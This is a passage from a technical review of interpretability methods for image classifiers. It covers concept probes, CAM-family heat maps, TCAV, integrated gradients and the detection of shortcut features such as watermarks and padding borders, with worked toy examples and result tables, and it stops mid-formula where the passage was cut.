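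The accuracy result is strong evidence that high accuracy doesn't establish what the direction represents. The similarity is harder to interpret, because the false positives came from the ordinary probe. Any probe that separates high-scoring images from low-scoring ones will tend to point in the same direction as the probe that produced the scores, whatever that probe had learned. The directions for "sink" and "toilet" have no such link, so a better baseline would be to train a probe on shuffled labels, collect the images it classifies as positive, and train a second probe on those.

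Some of the shared evidence belongs to the object itself. The false positives for "building" suggested that the probe relied on sky, and those for "car" suggested roads and buildings. But those for "dog" suggested features of living animals, such as fur and faces, which dogs share with cats.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting the shared part from the ordinary direction. At a similarity of 0.62, the remaining vector is about 78% as long as the original. For "car", synthetic images optimised to match the remaining direction showed much less road and vegetation. They suggest subtraction as a way to clean up a direction, but note that it may work less well than adding difficult negative images to the training set.

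### Three measures of alignment

The same study then compared five ways of finding a direction:

- The *ordinary probe* is the logistic regression described above.
- The *mean difference* subtracts the average activations of the negative images from those of the positive images.
- The *mask-trained probe* calculates a score Σₖ *v*ₖᵢ*z*ₖᵢ at each position, applies the sigmoid, and learns to match the concept's mask after shrinking it to the 7 × 7 grid.
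- The *mixture* is an equal blend of the ordinary and mask-trained directions.
- The *joint probe* minimises both losses together, with 99% of the weight on classification.

In the toy map, the sigmoid turns the position scores 8, 3, −1 and −2 into 1.00, 0.95, 0.27 and 0.12. If the mask marks only the top-left position as "ball", training mainly lowers the second value.

Each method also had a version with equal weights at all positions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues evaluated how well all ten *aligned* with the concept, meaning how far they captured the concept itself.

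**Hard accuracy** is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds are replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. A probe that recognises horses by the pasture around them should score poorly on these images.

**The segmentation score** is the share of the positive evidence that falls inside the concept's outline. The probe's constant *b* is divided equally among the positions so the position scores add up to the total. In the toy example, a constant of −4 would change the scores to 7, 2, −2 and −3. If the ball occupies only the first position, the segmentation score is 7 / (7 + 2) = 0.78.

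**Augmentation robustness** measures whether the direction ignores changes that leave the concept in place. If such a change alters the activations by **Δz**, and **v** has length one, the measure is

1 − average of |**v** · **Δz**| / ‖**Δz**‖.

A value of 1 means the activations changed only at right angles to the concept direction. The changes to the images were a horizontal flip, a conversion to grey, added noise and a new background.

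The table gives the averages over five repeats, with 50 positive and 50 negative training images. The last column shows robustness to a new background.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, flattened | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference, flattened | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Mask-trained, flattened | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
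| Mixture, flattened | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Joint, flattened | 81.5% | 54.4% | 0.147 | 0.961 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixture, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |
| Joint, pooled | 82.1% | 54.7% | 0.152 | 0.956 |

The ordinary flattened probe's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 55.1% when the backgrounds changed, only five points above guessing. Pooling improved accuracy and hard accuracy for every method, even though the pooled probes had 49 times fewer weights. Mask-trained probes had the best hard accuracy but were much worse on ordinary photographs. The pooled mixture was a good compromise, since it matched the best ordinary accuracy and its hard accuracy was only about two points below that of the pooled mask-trained probe.

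The fall in hard accuracy may overstate how flawed the directions are. A new background changes the activations throughout a late layer, including those over the object, and ResNet-50 may represent a pasted horse poorly. The new background could also shift all the scores up or down, so that a threshold set on normal photographs no longer suits them. Measuring how often a positive image scores higher than a negative one would avoid the threshold problem.

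The other two measures need baselines as well. A probe that spread its evidence evenly over the image would get a segmentation score equal to the concept's average share of the area, so 0.161 could be good for small objects and bad for large ones. Probes trained on masks also have an advantage on this measure. For robustness, a random direction in 100,352 dimensions would score about 0.997, so the ordinary probe's 0.938 shows considerable sensitivity to the background, even though it looks close to perfect.

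The methods also picked up different parts of the object. For "car", the ordinary probe responded to wheels and the road beneath them, while the mask-trained probe responded to shiny metal. Metal is spread over the whole car, so detecting it helps fill in the car's outline, but neither metal nor wheels define a car.

More training images helped the ordinary and mask-trained probes. The mean difference worked well with few images but barely improved with more, because averaging gives rare counterexamples little influence. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show a pasture and one shows a beach, the beach photograph hardly changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

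### The "building" probe and the upper corners

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped the position scores of the flattened "building" probe and found that it relied heavily on the upper corners of the image, especially the upper left. They suspect that these corners help to show whether a photograph was taken outdoors, perhaps because they often contain sky. The probe's reliance on the corners was hard to see in the other visualisations they tried.

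They were surprised that the maps highlighted a corner rather than the whole sky, and suggested that zero padding lets the network mark absolute positions. A simpler explanation for the flattened probe is that it has separate weights for each position, so it can detect sky using only the positions where sky is most informative. For example, a building may cover the middle of the picture but often leave the upper corners clear.

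This explanation doesn't work for the pooled probe, which gives each channel the same weight everywhere. The pooled probe was much less likely to pick out the corners, but it still sometimes did. It can single out a corner only if the activations there differ from those elsewhere, and padding could plausibly cause such a difference. Comparing the same patch of sky in a corner and near the centre would test whether it does.

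### Evidence that a concept is decodable

The weakest of the three claims is that the concept is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. This requires accuracy above chance on new images, with no image used for both training and testing. With 200 balanced test images, guessing would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases, so a probe accuracy of 56% is weak evidence that the concept is decodable.

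*Control labels* help check the procedure. The analyst shuffles the labels among the images, then retrains and retests the probe. Training accuracy will usually stay at 100%, because the probe has so many weights, but test accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it doesn't, information is probably leaking from the training set into the test set, for instance through near-duplicate photographs. An untrained network gives a second control, as it does for clusters.

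Low accuracy doesn't prove that the concept is missing. The layer may represent it in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or the training set may be too small, as in many of Net2Vec's failures.

### Evidence that a direction represents the concept

Control labels can't show whether a probe has learned the named concept or something correlated with it. Suppose pasture appears in 90% of horse photographs and 10% of the others. A probe that detects only pasture will classify 90% of the photographs correctly, and shuffling the labels will reduce its accuracy to chance, as it would for a probe that detects horses.

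To distinguish a horse detector from a pasture detector, the analyst needs *hard negatives*, which are images that show the concept's usual surroundings without the concept, such as empty pastures. The analyst also needs positives in unusual settings, such as horses on beaches. A pasture detector gets both groups entirely wrong. The analyst should report accuracy for each group separately, because a test set that mirrors the original photographs would contain few of either. If the claim is about horses in particular, the hard negatives should also include similar objects, such as donkeys.

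A quick first check on a probe is to look at the images that score highest. When Been Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the direction had picked up suits or ties. Fong and Vedaldi recommend looking at examples from across the range of scores as well as the top few.

A direction that passes these tests is a good detector of the concept. It may still differ from the direction the network adds when the concept is present, as the example of overlapping ball and grass patterns showed. A concept may also have more than one direction, as the local embeddings suggest.

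### Evidence that the classifier uses the concept

A probe can decode a concept perfectly even when the concept has no effect on the output. If the toy layer had a third channel that responded only to sky, and the final layer gave it a weight of zero for every class, a probe could detect sky without error, but changing that channel would leave every logit the same. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes the same objection to *Network Dissection*, which matches channels to concepts without testing what happens when a channel is removed.

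To show that a network uses a concept, the analyst has to change the activations along the concept's direction and compare the effect on the prediction with that of equally large changes along random directions. TCAV's sensitivity score is a version of this test for very small changes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a small step along "dog" directions in ResNet-50 raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. This is good evidence that the directions are related to how the network recognises dogs, even though the same kinds of probe did badly on images with replaced backgrounds.

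Been Kim and colleagues tested their method in a case where they had a good idea of what the network used. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the picture. All four networks relied on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied on it more. The sensitivity scores followed both patterns closely, though a caption is much easier to separate from a photograph than a horse is from its pasture.

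They also point out that any set of images will produce a direction, even a random set. They therefore retrain the probe, typically 500 times, against different random images and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a "dotted" direction that had seemed important for zebras in one layer. It guards against results that arise by chance from the choice of random images, but it can't rule out that the probe has confused horses with pastures, because the horse photographs show the same pastures in every run.

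An intervention is only as specific as the direction it uses. If the "horse" direction also encodes pasture, a change in the prediction doesn't show which of the two the classifier relied on. The analyst should therefore test the direction on hard negatives before using it to explain a prediction.

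## How much does each region contribute to the prediction?

A probe can detect grass in a layer, but it doesn't show whether the grass raised or lowered a class's logit in a particular photograph. To find out, attribution methods divide the logit among regions or concepts. In ResNet-50 and similar networks, the logit can be divided exactly among the positions of the last feature map. Dividing it among pixels, or among positions in earlier layers, requires approximations, and different methods can give very different answers.

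### Dividing the logit among positions

ResNet-50 averages the position vectors of its last feature map and then applies a linear layer. Let **h**ᵢ be the vector at position *i*, *N* the number of positions, **w** the weights for a class and *b* the constant. The logit is

*b* + **w** · (Σᵢ **h**ᵢ / *N*) = *b* + Σᵢ (**w** · **h**ᵢ) / *N*.

Position *i* contributes **w** · **h**ᵢ / *N* to the pooled score, which follows from the equivalence between pooled and position scores described earlier. The constant is not part of any position's contribution.

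Suppose the class "ball" now has a weight of 1 for round shapes and −1 for grass, with no constant. The toy map gives:

| Position | Vector | Score, **w** · **h** | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.25 |
| Bottom right | (0, 2) | −2 | −0.5 |

The contributions of all the positions add up to the logit, 0.5. A region's contribution is the sum of its positions' contributions, which is 1.25 for the top row and −0.75 for the bottom row. The regions' contributions also add up to the logit whenever the regions cover the grid without overlapping.

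A region's total contribution depends on its size. In a 7 × 7 map, 40 positions of sky that score 1 each contribute 40/49 ≈ 0.82, while three positions on a bird's head that score 10 each contribute 30/49 ≈ 0.61. The average score per position is therefore worth reporting alongside the total.

A region can contribute a lot to a class's score without looking like a typical member of the class. Boubekki and Clemmensen compared each class's weight vector in a ResNet-34 with the pooled vectors of that class's images. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.5 on all three of their datasets, whereas it was 0.79 to 0.93 when they used the centre of the class's images instead of the weight vector. The weights separate a class from the other classes, so they needn't point towards its typical images.

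A class's logit also doesn't explain why the network preferred that class to another. Suppose the class "balloon" has weights of 1 and −2. Its logit for the toy map is −0.5, so "ball" wins by 1. The top-left position scores 4 for both classes, so the whole margin comes from the grass, which counts more heavily against "balloon". To explain a choice between two classes, the analyst should subtract one weight vector from the other and use the result to divide the difference in logits among the positions.

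All these figures are exact for the position vectors, but not for the pixels at the same positions. A stage 4 vector can depend on most of the image, so a contribution of 1.25 from the top row of the grid may partly reflect evidence in the lower half of the image.

### Class activation mapping and its relatives

*Class activation mapping* (CAM) displays the position scores as a heat map. It requires a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Later methods replace that layer's weights with gradients, so they also work for other networks and earlier layers. In the formulas below, *h*ₖᵢ is the activation of channel *k* at position *i*, and *g*ₖᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as that activation changes.

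| Method | Value at position *i* |
|---|---|
| CAM | Σₖ *w*ₖ*h*ₖᵢ |
| Grad-CAM | Σₖ *ḡ*ₖ*h*ₖᵢ, where *ḡ*ₖ is the average of *g*ₖᵢ over all positions |
| HiResCAM | Σₖ *g*ₖᵢ*h*ₖᵢ |
| LayerCAM | Σₖ max(*g*ₖᵢ, 0) *h*ₖᵢ |

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole grid. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) introduced HiResCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for every position. LayerCAM does the same but sets negative gradients to zero.

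In the last feature map of ResNet-50, the gradient is *w*ₖ/*N* at every position, so averaging it over positions doesn't change it. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same map for such a network, up to a constant factor. LayerCAM can still differ because it drops the channels with negative weights. On the toy map, LayerCAM gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, while Grad-CAM gives 1, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5.

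Software usually sets the negative values of a finished map to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. The toy Grad-CAM map becomes 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, which no longer shows the evidence against the class. Rescaling also hides the absolute size of the contributions. Dividing every activation by ten would lower the logit to 0.05 but leave the displayed map unchanged, so analysts should save the raw values too.

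### How averaging gradients misplaces credit

In earlier layers, a channel's gradient usually varies from position to position, so Grad-CAM's averaging can credit the wrong positions. Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, with activations of 1 and 3 and gradients of 2 and −1. Raising the first activation would raise the logit, but raising the second would lower it.

HiResCAM assigns the two positions scores of 2 and −3. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by the average gradient, 0.5, and assigns 0.5 and 1.5, so its map is strongest where the activation lowers the class score. LayerCAM assigns 2 and 0, which locates the positive evidence correctly but omits the negative evidence.

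Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They adapted VGG16, a classifier that flattens its last feature map instead of averaging it, and fixed all the weights from the bottom nine rows of the map's 14 × 14 grid at zero, so the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified images reasonably well. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for a version without these weights fixed at zero.

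They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip. For each heat map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the hidden strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other, while HiResCAM scored zero on both. A uniform map would have scored 49%, so Grad-CAM's maps were weighted towards the visible part, but they also highlighted an animal that could not have influenced the prediction.

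HiResCAM's map was also misleading because it was blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% was hidden. The network does not use the bottom nine rows of the grid, but many of the pixels beneath them lie in the receptive fields of the rows above and still affect the output through them. HiResCAM correctly assigned no contribution to the bottom nine rows, but upsampling the map made the pixels beneath them appear to have no effect.

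The averaging problem doesn't affect the last feature map of ResNet-50, where the gradients are equal at every position. It can arise when an analyst applies Grad-CAM to an earlier stage to get a finer map. HiResCAM avoids the averaging there, but its guarantee covers only the last convolutional layer of networks that end in a single linear layer. Elsewhere, multiplying an activation by its gradient can misstate the activation's contribution. For example, a unit that computes max(*x* − 1.5, 0) outputs 0.5 when *x* is 2. The gradient is 1, so the product is 2, four times the output.

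### Saliency maps from sharing ratios

Kim and colleagues start from Grad-CAM's score for each position of the last feature map, subtract that position's average score over all classes and set negative results to zero. If "ball" and "balloon" were the only classes in the toy example, the ball at the top left would lose all its credit, because it scores 4 for both. They then spread each position's score over the pixels according to its instance-specific effective receptive field, which they build from sharing ratios, instead of upsampling the scores.

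They compared their maps with twelve other methods on 752 images from ImageNet-S50, a dataset with outlined objects. Three of their measures were:

- **Attribution localisation** is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the object.
- **Fidelity** tests whether the map predicts changes in the logit. The test sets 200 random pixels to zero, records how far the logit falls, and adds up the map's values at those pixels. The score is the correlation between the fall and the sum over repeated random choices.
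- **Stability** is the largest change in the map relative to the size of a small random change in the image, so lower is better.

The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50.

| Method | Map resolution | Localisation | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 224 × 224 | 0.498 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 × 7 | 0.424 | 0.128 | 0.757 |
| LayerCAM | 28 × 28 | 0.423 | 0.135 | 0.486 |
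| Sharing ratios | 7 × 7 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.600 |
| Sharing ratios | 28 × 28 | 0.579 | 0.142 | 0.375 |
| Sharing ratios | 224 × 224 | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.104 |

Kim and colleagues were testing their own method, and its lead in fidelity is small. The best sharing-ratio map had a correlation of 0.142 and LayerCAM had 0.135, with no error ranges. A correlation of 0.142 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the logit's fall. The test may be too weak to separate good maps from mediocre ones, since 200 scattered pixels make up only 0.4% of the image. The sharing-ratio map at full resolution looks the most detailed, but its fidelity was lower than Grad-CAM's.

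The lead in localisation is much larger (0.579 against Grad-CAM's 0.424), but some of it comes from how the method processes the class scores. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the class average but kept the negative values, the full-resolution map scored 0.439 for localisation and 0.078 for fidelity. Setting the negative values to zero raised localisation to 0.576 but fidelity only to 0.082. A fairer comparison would apply the same subtraction to Grad-CAM.

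It is also unclear how much finer maps help, since they seem to matter much more for VGG16 than for ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, the 7 × 7 sharing-ratio map already had most of the advantage over Grad-CAM. On VGG16, the 7 × 7 map scored 0.424, slightly below Grad-CAM's 0.431, while the 28 × 28 map scored 0.566.

### Why good localisation is not faithfulness

A map is *faithful* if it shows what the network used. Localisation scores instead measure whether the map covers the object. Draelos and Carin give the example of a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water and get a poor localisation score, while a map that outlined the boat would score well but hide the classifier's reliance on the water.

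Draelos and Carin trained a version of ResNet-34 that ends in a single linear layer without average pooling, so HiResCAM, unlike Grad-CAM, exactly reproduces the model's calculation of the logit. On the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM's maps still overlapped the labelled objects slightly better, with an average intersection over union of 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

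*Guided backpropagation* traces the logit back to the pixels but passes only positive signals through each ReLU. In Kim and colleagues' test, it beat Grad-CAM on localisation, but its fidelity was close to zero. Draelos and Carin cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which guided backpropagation still gave convincing pictures after the network's weights were randomised. The method tends to recover the edges in the photograph, which often belong to the main object.

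Stability doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable.

Draelos and Carin are too strict in arguing that only a mathematical proof can show that an explanation method is faithful. Taimeskhanov and colleagues could judge the explanation maps because they had built the network so that part of the image had no effect. Interventions on ordinary networks can also provide evidence. Proofs also have limits. The proof for HiResCAM covers grid positions and doesn't show which pixels the network used.

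### From places to concepts

A heat map might show that the left side of a photograph raised the logit without showing whether the cause was a wheel, red paint or the road. Methods that rewrite position vectors as amounts of concepts allow the analyst to divide the logit among those concepts instead. Suppose

**h**ᵢ = Σ*q* *u*ᵢ*q* **v***q* + **e**ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ*q* is the amount of concept *q* at position *i*, **v***q* is its direction and **e**ᵢ is the part that the concepts don't reproduce. In the last feature map, concept *q* contributes

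Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*q* (**w** · **v***q*) / *N*,

and the leftover part contributes Σᵢ (**w** · **e**ᵢ) / *N*. If the concepts in the toy map are (1, 0) for the ball and (0, 1) for grass, the ball contributes 1.5 and the grass −1. Nothing is left over. In practice the leftover part can be large, so the analyst should report its contribution with the others.

TCAV measures something different, the logit's *sensitivity* to a concept. It multiplies the gradient of the logit by the concept direction that the probe has learned:

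*S* = **g** · **v**.

A positive *S* means that a small step in the concept's direction would raise the logit. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which *S* is positive.

Sensitivity doesn't depend directly on how much of the concept an image contains. After average pooling, the toy classifier's gradient is (1, −1) for every image, so the ball direction has a TCAV score of 100% and the grass direction has a score of 0%, even if half the images contain no ball. At earlier layers the gradient varies between images, so the score can take intermediate values. The score still depends only on the sign of *S* for each image, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 100%.

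CRAFT, whose patterns come from matrix factorisation, measures importance by variance. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the logit *y*. If *m* stands for a concept's multiplier, its importance is

average of var(*y* | all multipliers except *m*) / var(*y*).

This quantity, called the *total Sobol index*, is the share of the variation that the concept can still cause, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed. In the toy map, *y* = 1.5*m*₁ − *m*₂. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 2.25 to 1, so the ball's importance is 69% and the grass's is 31%. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show that the grass lowers the logit. When concepts interact, the variation caused by their interaction is counted for each of them. If the logit were *m*₁ × *m*₂, each concept's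 importance would be 57%, and the total would exceed 100%.

*Integrated gradients* keeps the sign. It starts with every concept at zero, raises all the amounts together to their actual values and averages each concept's gradient along the way. If *f* is the logit and **u** the list of amounts, concept *q* receives

*u**q* × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(α**u**)/∂*u**q* dα.

The contributions add up to the logit for the actual concept amounts minus the logit with every concept at zero. For the unit max(*x* − 1.5, 0) with *x* = 2, the gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 for the last quarter, so the contribution is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which matches the output. The method's main weakness is that the path passes through scaled-down activations that may never have occurred in training.

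Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, measure a concept's contribution to the class score by replacing channels. They train a small branch of the classifier to imitate CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that the branch can score any concept with a name. They locate the concept by applying Grad-CAM's formula to its score instead of the class's. They then rank the pooled channels by their importance for the concept and replace the top ones, for instance 20, one after another with the average value of all channels in the layer. The contribution is the area under the curve of the falling class score, and it can be negative.

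This method works at any layer and needs no labelled outlines. However, replacing a channel removes everything it represents. If a channel represents both birds and car wheels, the measured contribution of "wheel" will include some of the network's evidence for birds.

### Tracing concepts between layers

The same tools can measure how a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. Kowal and colleagues did this for whole classes by extending TCAV. For each image segment that belongs to the later concept, they calculate whether a small step in the earlier concept's direction would bring the later layer's vector closer to the later concept's cluster centre. The strength of the link is the share of segments for which it would. (Their published formula uses the gradient of the distance, which falls as the vector gets closer, so it needs a minus sign for positive values to mean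 support.)

To test the concepts, Kowal and colleagues picked one at random in each of four layers and subtracted increasing amounts of its direction from the activations. Averaged over 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell faster than it did with random directions, so the concepts do affect the network's predictions. As evidence for the links, which this test didn't involve, they showed that concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to come from segments that produced higher logits when given to the network alone. This evidence is indirect, because a segment that shows the object clearly could score high on both measures.

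Kim and colleagues, in their paper of May 2026, trace concepts within a single image. Their *interlayer concept graph* has concepts as its nodes and contributions as its links. They build it as follows:

1. Write the position vectors of each chosen layer as weighted sums of that layer's cluster centres.
2. Calculate how much each concept contributes to the class's logit, summed over all positions, and keep the most important concepts as nodes.
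3. To link an earlier layer to a later one, rebuild the earlier layer's activations from its concepts and run only the part of the network between the two layers.
4. Measure how well the result matches a concept **v***t* in the later layer, using the score Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*t* cos(**x̃**ᵢ, **v***t*). Here **x̃**ᵢ is the resulting vector at position *i*, and *u*ᵢ*t* is the amount of the later concept there.
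5. Divide this score among the earlier concepts by integrated gradients and add up each concept's share over all positions.

Suppose the later concept "bird chest" has an amount of 2 at one position and 1 at another, and the resulting vectors have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 with that concept. The score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3. Step 5 might then assign 1.4 to "red", 1.1 to "feathers" and −0.2 to "leaves". Because cosine similarity ignores length, an earlier concept that only makes the later vector longer gets no credit.

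Kim and colleagues chose integrated gradients after comparing it with other attribution methods on 100 ImageNet validation images. In the deletion test, they set the earlier concepts to zero in order of importance and tracked the highest cosine similarity between the later concept and any position. A good ranking should make this similarity fall quickly. In the insertion test, they added the concepts back in the same order, and a good ranking should make the similarity rise quickly. Integrated gradients gave the steepest curves in both tests, across pairs of layers from stage 1 to stage 4 of ResNet-50. During insertion, the similarity sometimes rose above its normal level before all the concepts were restored, which suggests that some earlier concepts suppress later ones.

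The tests are good evidence that integrated gradients ranks the concepts better than the alternatives, but they may favour it. They delete concepts by setting them to zero, and integrated gradients also measures each concept's contribution relative to zero.

A bigger concern is that the graph describes the rebuilt activations, which differ noticeably from the originals, as the earlier comparison with autoencoders showed. A link could therefore be correct for the rebuilt activations but miss something the network used in the originals. A stricter test would subtract one concept from the original activations, leave the unexplained part in place and check whether the later concept weakens. Kim and colleagues describe their framework as a way to generate plausible explanations and do not claim that it formally identifies causes.

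### Deleting a region without creating a new pattern

Setting a region's activations to zero seems to be the most direct test of its contribution, but it can also introduce new features. Suppose a row of the grass channel has the values 2, 2, 2 and 2, and a filter in the next layer subtracts each value from the one on its left. The filter outputs 0, 0 and 0, because an even lawn has no edges. If the analyst sets the last two values to zero, the output becomes 0, 2 and 0. The later layers now receive an edge that was not in the photograph, and this edge may change the logit.

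A block of positions where every channel is zero is probably also rare in ordinary photographs, since even plain sky usually activates some channels. The later layers have had little training on such a pattern, so their response may be due more to the blank area than to the missing object.

The last feature map of ResNet-50 is an exception, because only averaging and a linear layer follow it. Setting the bottom row of the toy map to zero raises the logit from 0.5 to 1.25, which exactly matches the row's contribution of −0.75. Even here, zero is only one possible reference, and using it compares the grass with nothing. The analyst could instead compare the grass with an average patch of the picture by replacing both bottom vectors with the map's average vector, (1.5, 1). The logit then rises to 1.5, so the bottom row's effect is −1.

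Several alternatives make the test less artificial:

- **Average replacement** uses the layer's average vector over many images. It keeps the activations at a normal scale, although the average vector may not resemble any real patch.
- **Resampling** uses vectors from the same positions in other photographs and averages the results over many replacements. The vectors are realistic, but they may not fit their new surroundings.
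- **Gradual suppression**, as in Kowal and colleagues' test, removes a concept in small steps and compares the effect with that of random directions.
- **Replacement in the image** covers the region's pixels with a blur or a plausible background. This also removes evidence that reaches the logit through neighbouring positions, though the choice of fill matters, as it does for cut-out regions.

Whether the analyst replaces a region's feature vectors with zeros, averages or resampled vectors, doing the same to control regions of equal size and shape shows how much of the change in the prediction comes from disturbing the feature map at all. If the three replacements rank the regions differently, the ranking depends too much on the replacement to support a claim about which region mattered most.

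Deleting one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, as can covering one small patch of an image. If a unit takes the maximum over two wheels, each with an activation of 4, deleting either wheel alone leaves the output at 4, but deleting both reduces it to 0. The analyst should therefore delete copies of a pattern together as well as separately.

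## Which faults in classifiers have these features exposed?

The best-documented faults are *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the label means. Ordinary test accuracy seldom reveals them, because the test images usually come from the same sources as the training images and contain the same shortcuts. Researchers have grouped images by a classifier's features or attributions and found that classifiers respond to watermarks, picture borders, bird feeders and sticking plasters. The evidence is much stronger in some cases, mainly because only some researchers then changed the suspected feature in new images.

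### How to find a shortcut

The search usually has four steps:

1. Group the images of one class, or regions of those images, by their features or by their contributions to the class's logit.
2. Look for a group whose members share something unrelated to the label.
3. Measure how much the shared pattern contributes to the logit.
4. Remove the pattern from some new images, add it to others, and see whether the predictions change.

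The cluster of people holding fish that Bäuerle and colleagues found covers the first two steps. To complete the search, an analyst would measure how much the hands and faces contribute to the logit for "tench", then test the network on tench without people and on people holding other things. A network can fail one of these tests and pass the other. If it doesn't label a tench photographed alone as "tench", it relies on the person to recognise the fish. If it labels someone holding a loaf of bread as "tench", the person is enough to produce the label without the fish.

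### A tag on horses and a border around aeroplanes

The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small patches and has no learned feature maps.

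Researchers used *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) to explain individual predictions. LRP works back through the model from the class score, dividing each unit's share among its inputs, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. On some horse photographs, the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's map was strongest in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

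When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the images, the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" prediction weakened greatly, but the neural network's barely changed. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The tag is therefore a well-confirmed shortcut for the Fisher-vector classifier, but the neural network did not use it.

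Clustering the heat maps revealed a different fault in the neural network. The clustering method, *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), links each map to the maps most similar to it and separates the maps into groups with few links between them. For the Fisher-vector classifier, it divided the horse photographs into four groups, with relevance on the horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in upright pictures, or on the tag in wide ones.

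The neural network's heat maps for the "aeroplane" class included an unexpected group with relevance along the picture's edges. The network needed square inputs, so the photographs were padded with extra pixels, which were mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this pattern. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly, which confirms that it was sensitive to the border.

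### The search across ImageNet

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to a VGG-16 network and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They could not examine every cluster, so they scored and ranked the classes by the distance between clusters relative to the spread within them. They checked 103 classes by hand: the top 20, the bottom 20 and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes were suspicious, but in the other two groups it was little better than chance. A low score did not guarantee that a class had no shortcuts.

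The suspicious clusters included garbage trucks with a watermark, cartons overlaid with Chinese characters, mountain bikes inside a grey border, and stoles on mannequins. The images in a cluster from the "laptop" class showed the same computer-drawn lid with different pictures on it.

Anders and colleagues also clustered attributions at hidden layers. Laptop lids and borders, which vary little in appearance or position across images, stood out most at the input. For "swimming trunks", the clusters separated best at an intermediate layer. The two most distinct clusters there contained valid pictures of trunks, and only the third showed men's bare upper bodies, so a distinct cluster does not always indicate a fault.

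Some of the candidates were tested by pasting each pattern into every validation image from 100 classes. The garbage-truck watermark barely affected accuracy, despite its high relevance in the heat maps. The Chinese characters had a clearer effect, and the lines of a jigsaw puzzle made accuracy collapse.

A fall in accuracy does not by itself confirm a shortcut, because a pattern pasted over a picture also hides part of it. The number of images whose predicted label changes to "carton" or "jigsaw puzzle" would be more informative. The jigsaw lines may not be a shortcut at all, since a jigsaw puzzle is a picture cut into interlocking pieces.

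### Bird feeders and pooled features

The strongest confirmation on ImageNet comes from Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, who used one pooled vector per image. For each class, they multiplied every channel's pooled value by the class's weight for that channel. The result, **ψ**, is a list of contributions that add up to the logit, apart from the constant *b*. They then applied principal component analysis to the class's training images to find the directions **v**ₗ in which these lists varied most. If **ψ̄** is the class average and *s*ₗ is the sum of the entries of **v**ₗ, component *l* contributes

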